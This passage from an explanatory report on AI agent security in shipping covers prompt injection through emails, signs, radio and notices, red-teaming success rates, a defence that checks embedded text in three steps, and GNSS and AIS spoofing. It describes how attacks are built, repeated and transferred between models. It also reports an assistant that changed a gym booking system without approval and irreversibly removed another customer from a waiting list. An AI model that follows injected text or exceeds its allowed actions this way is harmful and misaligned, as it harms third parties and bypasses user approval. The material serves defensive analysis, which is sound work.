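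The agent's permissions made the attack worse at the fourth step. Its job was to read mail and propose a route, but the company also let it change the live record without a planner's approval. If the agent had been able to write only drafts, a planner could have telephoned the port before the record changed.

Identity was the problem at the fifth and sixth steps. The second agent correctly verified who had sent the plan but didn't check what the plan was based on, so a claim in a stranger's email went out as a company order. If the two agents had shared an account, the logs might not show which of them had acted.

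An agent's memory can prolong the damage. Suppose a planner recognises the false notice a day later, deletes it and corrects the route. The agent still has its saved note about the closure, and the following week it uses that note to send another ship to the same place. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risks of agents whose memory persists between sessions. The note may also be harder to question than the email, because it no longer looks like a message from outside.

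A forged notice could deceive a human planner too, even without hidden text. But a planner might find the wording odd or remember that the port usually announces closures through another channel. An agent can apply the false closure within minutes to every ship bound for that port, at night and with no colleague watching.

Researchers know less about how attacks spread from one agent to another than about attacks on a single model. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classifies defences for language models as well established and work on the risks among several agents as still exploratory.

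OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with somewhat encouraging results. An agent was given a browsing task on a computer without internet access, but it could reach a simulated message board where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed the instructions in none. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to normal use. The posts also had nothing to do with the agent's task, whereas the fictional shipping line has told its second agent to act on the first one's plans. A model can probably ignore a stranger's post more easily than it can question a plan from its usual source.

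### What six national cyber agencies warn about

In May 2026 six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which divides the risks of AI agents into five groups. The fleet examples in the table are invented.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example on the fictional line |
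|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires, or an attacker takes over its identity | An agent that only needs to read charter terms can also approve payments to fuel suppliers |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or barely separates one agent from another | The company withdraws the agent's right to send routes on Monday, but the agent keeps sending them until it restarts on Friday |
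| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in a way that nobody wanted | The agent receives an order to save fuel and slows three ships so much that they miss their berths |
| Structure | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | A false port closure passes from the planning agent to the agents that arrange crew changes and fuel deliveries |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which decision caused the outcome | Three agents keep separate logs, and none of the logs connects the wrong route with the email behind it |

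The groups overlap, and the port notice involves most of them. The agencies' example of a privilege risk closely resembles the port notice. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under a trusted name. The attacker enters through a tool rather than an email, so the companies that supply tools are also a source of risk.

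The attacker in a confused-deputy case can also be an employee. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change files across the whole system. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider does not have permission to delete them. At the fictional shipping line, a clerk without access to the payment system could similarly ask the agent to pay an invoice.

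The examples are hypothetical, so they show how an attack could develop but not how often such attacks happen.

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Summarising weather forecasts would probably qualify. Proposing routes might also qualify, provided a planner checks them and has enough time to do so. Sending routes to ships without approval seems too risky to qualify, even if the agent's proposals are usually good.

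### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its tools when nobody is attacking it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident in Australia that became public on 10 August. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system so it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal.

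The Australian agency linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective but in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. The other customer, who had no part in the conversation, lost a place in the class. A fleet agent that books berths, pilots or tugs could similarly take a booking from another company's ship, and a lost berth costs much more than a missed gym class.

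OpenAI measured a wider range of unintended harm in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. It placed the model in realistic versions of workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. Instructions were ambiguous, and files or accounts resembled one another, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI also tested whether it helped to give the model a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval.

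| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without it | GPT-6 Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The newer model did much better even without the policy. With the policy, it made fewer unauthorised transactions but disclosed data about as often as without it. A model can only ask for approval when it recognises that a step needs it, and it may not recognise this when attaching the wrong file to an email. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so a shipping company shouldn't expect 3% of its agent's ordinary work to go wrong. But charter departments have similarly confusing conditions, with near-identical contracts and several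 ships on similar voyages.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Early agents were easy to attack. Syed and colleagues cite a study of 30 agents with 1,054 test cases, in which about a quarter of the attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded. Current models are considerably more resistant, but the best public evidence for this comes from tests that used simulated offices, websites and code repositories and did not involve fleet agents or ships.

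The largest test was a competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The participant controls only the text of one marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In nearly all scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action of this kind, and in most, the agent's final answer also had to give no sign of it. A fleet planner whose assistant was attacked this way would read an ordinary-looking summary that left out the most important message.

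Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was highest, at 4.8%, for agents that worked with business tools, as the fictional office agent does. It was 3.1% for agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% for agents that wrote code.

The attackers could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas an outsider writing to a shipping line would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. However, that bound depends on who is attacking. OpenAI later tested an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the same competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. Wang and colleagues had already warned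 that benchmarks rely mainly on hand-written attacks, although 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed generated attacks automatically.

AI companies have since published figures for newer models. OpenAI had Gray Swan test GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions, and calculated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would succeed. OpenAI also runs internal tests with attacks generated by GPT-Red. The Decoder reported Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 5, also after 15 attempts. VentureBeat reported results for the older Claude Opus 4.6 from February, including tests with up to 200 attempts.

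| Source and target | What the rate measures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues: 13 models | One attempt, by people | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%) |
| The Decoder: Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% (Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5%) |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, internal test | One indirect attack by GPT-Red | 0.21% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%) |
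| VentureBeat: Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen | One attempt, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat: Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| VentureBeat: Claude Opus 4.6 writing code | At least one success in 200 attempts | 0% |

The two 8.5% figures in the table measure different things. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is the success rate of a single attempt, including many poor ones. For GPT-6 Astra, it is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, using attacks the organisers had selected, which is a far better result for the defender. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are harder to compare because the sets of attacks may differ. The improvements from one OpenAI model to the next and from one Anthropic model to the next are more certain.

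The Decoder also reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but it doesn't prove the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might encounter, up to about 2.3% of situations could still be vulnerable (the upper limit at 95% confidence). They also weren't a random sample of shipping work, where port notices, charter orders and weather warnings are supposed to change what the agent does.

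According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones, a rate about 75 times higher. A shipping company that looks only at the direct rate would badly underestimate the danger from emails its agent reads.

Progress is also uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 and its safeguards as less effective at blocking prompt injection. Yet The Decoder gives Mythos 5 a rate of 2.6% after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test, less than half that of Claude Opus 4.8. The two statements may refer to different tests or settings. A company that replaces the model behind its fleet agent should therefore repeat its own tests rather than assume that a newer model is safer. It will have to do this often because AI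 companies now release models every few months. Mowshowitz (2026) was already discussing the next Claude generation in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker can try more than once, and emails cost almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

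If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 0.21% rate from OpenAI's internal test, the chance is 19% for 100 attempts and 88% for 1,000. These figures count only attempted attacks, not all incoming mail.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and in practice they rarely are. One reason is that some agents and tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 100 companies each have their own agent, and one agent obeys every malicious email while the other 99 obey none. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks a company at random and sends it 100 emails still has only a 1% chance of success, not the 63% the formula gives. The formula overstates the danger to a randomly chosen target whenever the success rate differs between targets but stays the same for each target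 from one attempt to the next.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once within eight attempts and would be nearly certain to succeed long before the 200th. In the test, the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%. Attacks apparently succeeded quickly in some situations and almost never in others. A shipping company can't tell from the average which kind of situation its own agent is in.

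Attempts are also not independent because attackers learn from failures, and a message that worked once can work again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. An attacker who needed 100 attempts to find a working message may therefore need only one or two more to make it work again.

An attacker can also develop attacks on one system and use them against another. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If several shipping companies buy the same fleet agent, an attacker could test messages on one customer, or on a purchased copy, and send only the best one to the others, who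 would then see a single email instead of 100 failed attempts.

Failures can help the defender if somebody notices them. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting staff, who then block the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

no matter how many emails the attacker is prepared to send. David C recommends recording failed tool calls for this reason, since attackers will probably have to refine their messages and may reveal themselves while doing so. The 5% is an assumption, and an attacker who has practised on another company's agent would leave far fewer failures to find.

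## Can written words misdirect an AI that navigates?

The false port notice reached the fictional feeder ship as a route from its own company. If a language model also works on the bridge, words can affect the steering more directly, for example through a typed warning, the transcript of a radio call or a sign in front of a camera. This danger exists only where the software interprets language. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) notes that simpler image-recognition systems can't follow instructions on a sign. They may still mistake the sign for another object.

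We have so far found no public description of a language model steering a ship in commercial service, so the evidence comes from simulations, drones, small vehicles and a few research boats.

### A language model on the bridge

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigation-GPT*, describe an agent that keeps a lookout and advises the captain on avoiding collisions. It works in four steps:

1. Radar, AIS and cameras supply data on nearby ships, and software turns the data into sentences that give each ship's position, course, speed and distance.
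2. A large language model with 72 billion parameters divides the task into smaller ones and calls five tools. They fetch sensor data, calculate the closest point of approach, classify the encounter, assess the risk and carry out the chosen manoeuvre.
3. A smaller model with seven billion parameters recommends a manoeuvre. The team had trained it on 150,000 encounters among three ships, with solutions that experienced captains had checked.
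4. The large model reviews the recommendation and writes the final advice, usually a new heading or speed with its reasons.

Ma and colleagues tested the agent in simulation with a model of a 305-metre tanker. The simulator applied each new heading and speed directly, without an officer's approval. The agent avoided the other ships in head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, in one case with about 300 metres to spare. A decision took about 15 seconds, during which a ship at 8 knots travels about 60 metres.

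One of Ma and colleagues' tests is relevant to security, although they designed it for another purpose. The smaller model had recommended a turn to starboard (to the right), as the collision regulations require. The researchers then added a sentence reporting that a large area of fishing nets had suddenly appeared on that side. The large model dropped the turn and advised slowing down or stopping. With nets ahead and to the right, it chose a left turn, again overriding the smaller model's recommendation.

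Ma and colleagues count this as a strength, since no programmer had written a rule about nets. But one sentence can also override a model trained on the collision regulations. If the sentence were false, the ship could abandon a correct turn because of nets that don't exist. They didn't test a false report, so it is unknown whether the agent would have checked it against the radar and cameras first.

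Outside text can also arrive with ordinary traffic data. One of the training examples includes the other ship's name, which ships broadcast over AIS. A stranger chooses that text, though a name is too short for elaborate instructions. *CORALL*, a second project that uses a language model to decide how to avoid collisions, appears less exposed to such text because its model works from navigation data and calculated risk values. Its developers tested it on 22 standard encounters and on a rig that connects real hardware to a simulation.

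### Attacks through text

Neither project reports an attack on its model. The closest test is in *PINA*, where Liu, He and colleagues (2026) attacked NavGPT, an agent that follows written directions through indoor scenes, and another agent that plans drone flights. They had black-box access: they could add text to the agents' input but could not see or change the models inside. They prepared the text on a simulator that resembled the target, then used it on the target itself.

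The attack succeeded in 75% of tests on the indoor agent, whether it ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and in 100% of tests on the drone agent. Simpler injections succeeded in 0% to 50% of tests indoors and 62.5% to 84.6% outdoors. Liu and colleagues developed the attack only on the indoor agent with GPT-3.5, but it also worked on another model and a different kind of vehicle.

They also tried a simple defence of putting a reminder of the original goal before each instruction. It lowered the attack's success rate on the GPT-3.5 agent from 75% to 68.8%. The paper doesn't state how many routes the team tested, but most of its indoor rates are multiples of one-sixteenth. If there were 16 routes, the attack succeeded on 12 without the reminder and 11 with it, and a difference of one route could easily be chance.

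The headline rates need some caution too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer models resist injected text much better in office tests. The indoor agent also navigated poorly before anyone attacked it. Liu and colleagues measured this with a standard score, success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

For each of N routes, S is 1 if the agent reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route taken. An agent that always takes the shortest route scores 1, or 100 on the percentage scale used in the indoor tests. Without an attack, the indoor agent scored 14.3 with GPT-3.5 and 20 with GPT-4, and a shipping company would have rejected it at those scores. The attack cut them to 3.6 and 5.6.

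The drone agent, by contrast, always succeeded without an attack, so Liu and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure. Its 100% failure rate could therefore include harmless detours. The average navigation error rose from zero to about 82, compared with 20 to 34 under the simpler injections, so many deviations were probably large, but it is unclear how many would have been dangerous.

Robots that run on language models are also open to jailbreaks, in which the user persuades the model to ignore its safety rules. Liu and colleagues cite *BadRobot*, a 2024 study by Hangtao Zhang and others, as an example with physical robots. On the fictional line, a jailbreak would have to come from somebody who can already talk to the ship's model, such as a crew member, a shore operator or an intruder with a stolen password. A captain can already steer towards a sandbank without tricking a model, so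 a jailbreak adds most where the model is allowed to do things that the person isn't, as with the clerk and the payment system.

### Attacks through signs

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can read words that appear in a camera image. Burbano and colleagues tested misleading signs on two such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5. The tasks were choosing a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, finding a police car from a drone, and deciding what a car should do next. The attacker couldn't tamper with the vehicle or its software, but knew the model's task and standing instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand.

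The table gives the share of wrong decisions that the attacker wanted. In the first three rows, the researchers used images that had played no part in designing the signs.

| Task | Type of test | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe rooftop | Simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find a police car | Simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
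| Choose a car's next action | Street photographs with digital signs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Stop for an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | Robot car's camera and printed signs | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Stop for an obstacle, sign beside the path | Robot car's camera and printed signs | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the physical test, a second robot car blocked the way, and the correct decision was to stop. The researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the obstacle and the sign. In one case, GPT-4o described the obstacle and the risk of a collision in its written explanation but still gave the sign as a reason to drive on. The rates appear to count decisions on photographs from the robot's camera rather than collisions.

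In a separate simulation where the drone flew and landed, it chose the clear roof in every run without a sign, but the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with a sign. This shows that a wrong answer can persist as the camera's height and angle change, which a test on single photographs can't measure.

InternVL isn't the safer choice despite its lower rates, because it gave the wrong answer in a third of cases in the driving task even without a sign. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is easier to mislead because it reads better. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples, so a ship's model might be able to read a sign that the bridge crew can see but not understand.

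GPT-4o correctly ignored some plain signs and stopped for pedestrians, and the researchers had to search for versions of the signs that worked across many images. Someone with an improvised sign would probably succeed much less often than the table suggests.

### Some signs must be obeyed

A developer could block these attacks by removing all text from the camera images, but the ship would then miss genuine warnings. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built for a small Norwegian research vessel, that relies on understanding such warnings. After an alarm, a vision-language model chooses a short, cautious manoeuvre while a remote operator prepares to take over.

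The researchers tested models on 40 harbour scenes with diver flags, people in the water, fires and signs such as keep-out notices. Most models did well with the signs, which the researchers had added to real photographs with an image-editing model. The models had more trouble with the real diver flags and people in the water, which they often confused with buoys or clutter. The vessel's ability to respond to an unfamiliar keep-out sign is useful, but a prankster or an attacker could also put up a sign.

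The system's design limits what a false sign could achieve. Ordinary software first draws a set of short paths, removes any that cross land or pass too close to an obstacle in the image, and keeps up to 15 of the rest. The model can only choose one of these or hold the vessel's position, and the operator can override it at once. A false sign might stop the vessel or send it the wrong way across open water, but the model can't add a path through a quay. Christensen and colleagues tested the system in five runs on the water, at a cautious one knot and with alarms they triggered by hand. None of the runs included hostile signs.

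Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the underlying problem trust-boundary confusion. An agent receives orders from its user and also reads words in its surroundings, but it cannot tell from the image which words have authority. They built tests with both helpful and misleading text for agents that edit images or handle household objects, and ran them on seven models. They counted an agent as following the text if its plan moved closer to the text's instructions than to the user's request.

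Most of the seven models could read the text reliably, but they did not always act on it sensibly. GPT-4o followed 65% of helpful messages and 8% of misleading ones. GPT-5 followed no misleading messages, but only 3.7% of the helpful ones. A ship that behaved like GPT-5 would appear very secure in an attack test, but would usually ignore a sign closing the channel.

Chang and colleagues' defence calls the model three times. In the first call, the model lists all text and symbols in the image. In the second, it compares them with the user's order and with safety rules for the task, and decides whether they are helpful or misleading. In the third, it makes the plan, following the text and symbols if it judged them helpful and the user's order if not.

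| Model | Helpful messages followed, without defence | Helpful, with defence | Misleading messages followed, without defence | Misleading, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 99.0% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 100.0% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 98.0% | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 3.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

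By comparison, a filter that removed every embedded instruction from the images of a GPT-4o editing agent stopped all misleading messages but also all helpful ones. The three-part defence is clearly better, although it needs three model calls instead of one. It was much weaker against pixel changes calculated with full access to the model: agents still followed 34% to 56% of misleading messages. That attack would be hard for an outsider to carry out on a ship's camera.

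The researchers also demonstrated the defence on a real robot arm. The arm's GPT-4o agent raised an alert when defended, but without the defence it overlooked a handwritten note about wet paint and moved a toy. In edited street scenes, the defended agent ignored an advertisement containing an instruction to turn, but stopped for a road-closure sign. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't provide a success rate for driving or robots.

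For shipping, the hardest case is a forged warning that looks exactly like a real one. Most of the misleading messages in the tests asked for something odd, such as throwing a credit card in the bin, which a model can recognise as unrelated to its task. A false sign closing a channel is harder to reject because it is relevant to navigation. If the second call accepts the sign, the third follows it instead of the voyage order. Even a careful reading of the image won't reveal who put the sign there, so the ship needs another source, such as the port, to check it against.

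### What carries over to ships

No public test found so far has given misleading written instructions to an AI that navigates a ship. The nearest maritime research covers attacks on AI more broadly. *Adversarial AI testcases for maritime autonomous systems* reports that several kinds of attack worked against real systems, with varying severity, but that their effects differed from those in simpler laboratory settings. *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* describes authorised break-in tests on real AI systems and a remote operations centre. Neither paper gives a reason to apply the 87.8% result from a robot car to a feeder ship.

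Distance protects ships from most signs in open water. *RiverVLN* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a project on small boats that follow spoken-style directions along rivers, provides camera data for a rough estimate. The images are 1,280 pixels wide and cover about 91.5 degrees, so a letter of height h at distance d is roughly 623 × h/d pixels tall. A one-metre letter is about ten pixels tall at 60 metres but less than two at 370 metres, the distance a ship covers in one minute at 12 knots. If a model needs ten pixels to read a letter, a sign 370 metres away would need letters almost six metres high.

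The ten-pixel figure is an assumption, and a longer lens can make a sign legible from much farther away. Even so, a misleading sign is mainly a danger at berths, locks, bridges and harbour entrances, where ships pass close to land and have little room to correct a mistake.

**Weather** offers limited protection. When Burbano and colleagues added artificial rain to their images, the attack success rate against GPT-4o stayed at about 72% for the landing task and fell from 91% to 80% for the police car. Against InternVL, both rates rose. But a rain filter doesn't reproduce fog, darkness or salt on a lens. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) studied text in images at different font sizes and under different visual conditions, and found large differences between models. A shipping company would have to test its own model and camera in the conditions on its routes.

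**Radio messages** don't depend on distance from a camera. If software transcribes marine VHF radio and passes the text to a navigating model, anyone within radio range can speak to that model, and an ordinary voice call doesn't prove who is speaking. Christensen and colleagues mention a simulator study in which people trusted a conversational VHF system less than a human officer. The study didn't test whether false messages could mislead the system, and no test of this has turned up.

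**Electronic notices** are probably the most serious route of attack. They arrive as text, fog can't obscure them, and crews are supposed to change their plans in response. Navigation-GPT's response to the fishing nets shows that a short report can change a manoeuvre, and PINA shows that hostile text can mislead agents that plan routes. Nobody appears to have tested whether a hostile notice can mislead a maritime model. The risk also depends on whether the ship accepts notices only from verified senders, which would stop an outsider's forgery but not a false notice sent through a port system that an attacker controls.

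**Slower movement** can help or harm. A ship usually has time to look at a sign more than once before it turns. Wu and colleagues' boat uses this time against detection errors: before it moves on to the next part of its task, at least five of its latest eight observations must support the change. Suppose a false sign misleads the model in each observation with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it wins the vote is then

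P = Σ C(8, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 8.

Repeated checks lower the chance to about 1% at p = 20%, but raise it to 99.5% at p = 90%. They help against a sign that works occasionally, but slightly increase the risk from one that nearly always works. Real observations of the same sign also aren't independent, so a sign that misleads the model once may well do so again.

Once the ship has begun the wrong manoeuvre, its slow response is a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues note that boats drift, stop late and need room to turn, so a new command can't always correct a wrong decision. Their boats had a maximum commanded speed of 2 metres per second, while a loaded feeder ship at 12 knots moves three times as fast and has far more mass to stop. If a false closure notice makes the ship slow down in a busy approach, the ships behind it also have to react.

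## How do false positions and sensor data mislead an autonomous ship?

The collision-avoidance software on the fictional feeder ship uses positions, distances and images as input, so an attacker can mislead it without giving it written instructions. The table shows where each kind of interference enters the control chain.

| Interference | Where it enters the control chain | What the navigation software receives |
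|---|---|---|
| GNSS jamming | Satellite receiver | No position, or one with gaps |
| GNSS spoofing | Satellite receiver, then the autopilot, the chart display and the ship's own AIS broadcasts | A plausible position in the wrong place |
| False AIS messages | List of nearby ships | An invented ship, or a real one in the wrong place |
| Radar interference | Radar echoes, or the network that carries them | Extra echoes, or none where a vessel is |
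| Adversarial images | Object detection in camera images | A missed, invented or wrongly classified vessel |

Interference with satellite navigation signals corrupts the ship's position data, and false AIS messages, radar echoes and images mislead it about other vessels.

### False satellite positions

GNSS signals are faint by the time they reach a ship. Jamming covers them with noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger counterfeits, so the receiver calculates a false position while appearing to work normally. A jammed ship can detect the loss and enter a fallback state, a low-risk condition for when normal control can't be trusted, but a spoofed ship may detect no fault that would trigger that state.

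According to the University of Texas at Austin, two of its students gradually gained control of a yacht's navigation system in a test without setting off an alarm. They stood on the upper deck of the *White Rose of Drachs*, about 30 miles off the Italian coast, and transmitted counterfeit signals towards its two GPS antennas. Because the transmitter was on board, the test doesn't show how well an attacker on another ship or ashore would do.

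Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017), showed that the effect of false GPS signals can look like a slowly changing ocean current. Suppose the false position drifts to the right of the planned track at half a knot. The autopilot corrects to the left, as it would in a real current, and the chart display shows the ship on its track. But the ship is moving left of the track at half a knot, and after two hours it is a nautical mile from its displayed position.

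### Interference in real traffic

Each AIS broadcast contains the position calculated by the ship's receiver, so spoofing leaves traces in traffic records. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched for these traces in the records of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its previous movement, then flagged reports that were more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window were flagged. They then looked for places where several ships had episodes at the same time, because a faulty transponder affects only one ship.

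They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of the total. Half lasted no more than 40 minutes. The episodes clustered in 31 zones, and the evidence for spoofing varied:

- In 13 zones, including the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, outside reports supported it.
- In nine, including some in the Baltic, the tracks had a distinctive pattern but no outside report confirmed the cause.
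- In the other nine, mostly on inland rivers, the evidence was only suggestive.

Some ships appeared to sail in circles, and others appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. A crew would probably recognise either track as false. A smooth, straight false track is harder to spot, and it was the most common pattern, appearing in 14 zones.

The method can't detect a displacement of less than 5 km or an attack on a single ship. It would therefore have missed the slow drift in the example above, and the 0.7% is weak evidence of how often ships experience the spoofing that is hardest to notice. AIS records also don't show who sent the false signals.

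On 31 December 2024, the reported positions of almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico jumped north, south, east or west at the same time, far from any known conflict. These jumps are particularly hard to explain. An error in processing one coordinate could produce a similar pattern, but Raymaker and colleagues also found the jumps in a separate US government feed.

Interference has continued since then. In October 2025 MSCIO, an EU naval reporting centre, noted disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, the Persian Gulf and the Red Sea. The opinion article *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) opens with radio calls from seven ships approaching Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026. By October the UK government was advising the maritime sector to plan for disruption and practise using alternatives to GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's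 *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

### *MSC Antonia*

The best-known accident that analysts have linked to spoofing is the grounding of *MSC Antonia*, a 304-metre container ship bound for Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Raymaker and colleagues report that the ship was stuck for more than five weeks.

The better-supported date for the grounding of the MSC Antonia is 10 May 2025. Schuler (2025) gives that date in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, as do W.E. Cox's *New Casualty*, a notice from a claims firm, and Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia* gives 11 May. That date also appears in the title of a video described by the trade publication Riviera, but the video shows tugs already trying to free the ship, so it was probably filmed or posted the day after the grounding.

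Sources also disagree about where the ship ran aground. Schuler places it on the Eliza Shoals near Jeddah, while Riviera and Shipwreck Log place it about 100 nautical miles from the port. Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, attributed a group of AIS positions farther south to interference, so the reports of a grounding 100 nautical miles away may have repeated a false position.

There is strong evidence that the ship broadcast false positions. Maritime Risk International says the ship's AIS data at one point placed it some 80 km inland. The day before the grounding, the British maritime security service UKMTO reported that several ships in the Red Sea had experienced interference lasting hours. Raymaker and colleagues found that in January, ships near Port Sudan had followed false tracks along a latitude that matched *MSC Antonia*'s to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about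 one metre. On 21 January the bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 other vessels nearby showed this displacement at overlapping times. Such a close match makes a fault on *MSC Antonia* alone very unlikely.

The consistent false track also points to spoofing rather than jamming, which would have left gaps. Pole Star called the interference "jamming" but described fake signals that the receiver accepted as genuine, which is spoofing.

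The evidence that spoofing caused the grounding is weaker. Pole Star concluded from tracking data that it did, and Schuler's earlier *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (2025) reports that Windward, another company that analyses ship movements, considered it likely. But Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* says the shipping company MSC has not publicly confirmed that spoofing was the cause. The shipowners' association BIMCO says a container ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. No official investigation report has been found.

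Tracking data can't show which instruments the officers were using. A jump of 80 km inland is hard to overlook, so they may have known that the GNSS position was wrong and then made a mistake when working out the ship's location by other means. Or they may have trusted a less obvious false position. Spoofing probably contributed to the accident, but establishing how would require the ship's voyage recordings and the crew's testimony.

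The same caution applies to other cases. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), from a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation, says that groundings, collisions and fires have been attributed to spoofing. Raymaker and colleagues cite a Windward report that interference made the tanker *Front Eagle* appear to be in Iran before a collision in 2025. The report makes interference a possible cause but doesn't show that either crew relied on the false position.

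### Giving way to a ship that doesn't exist

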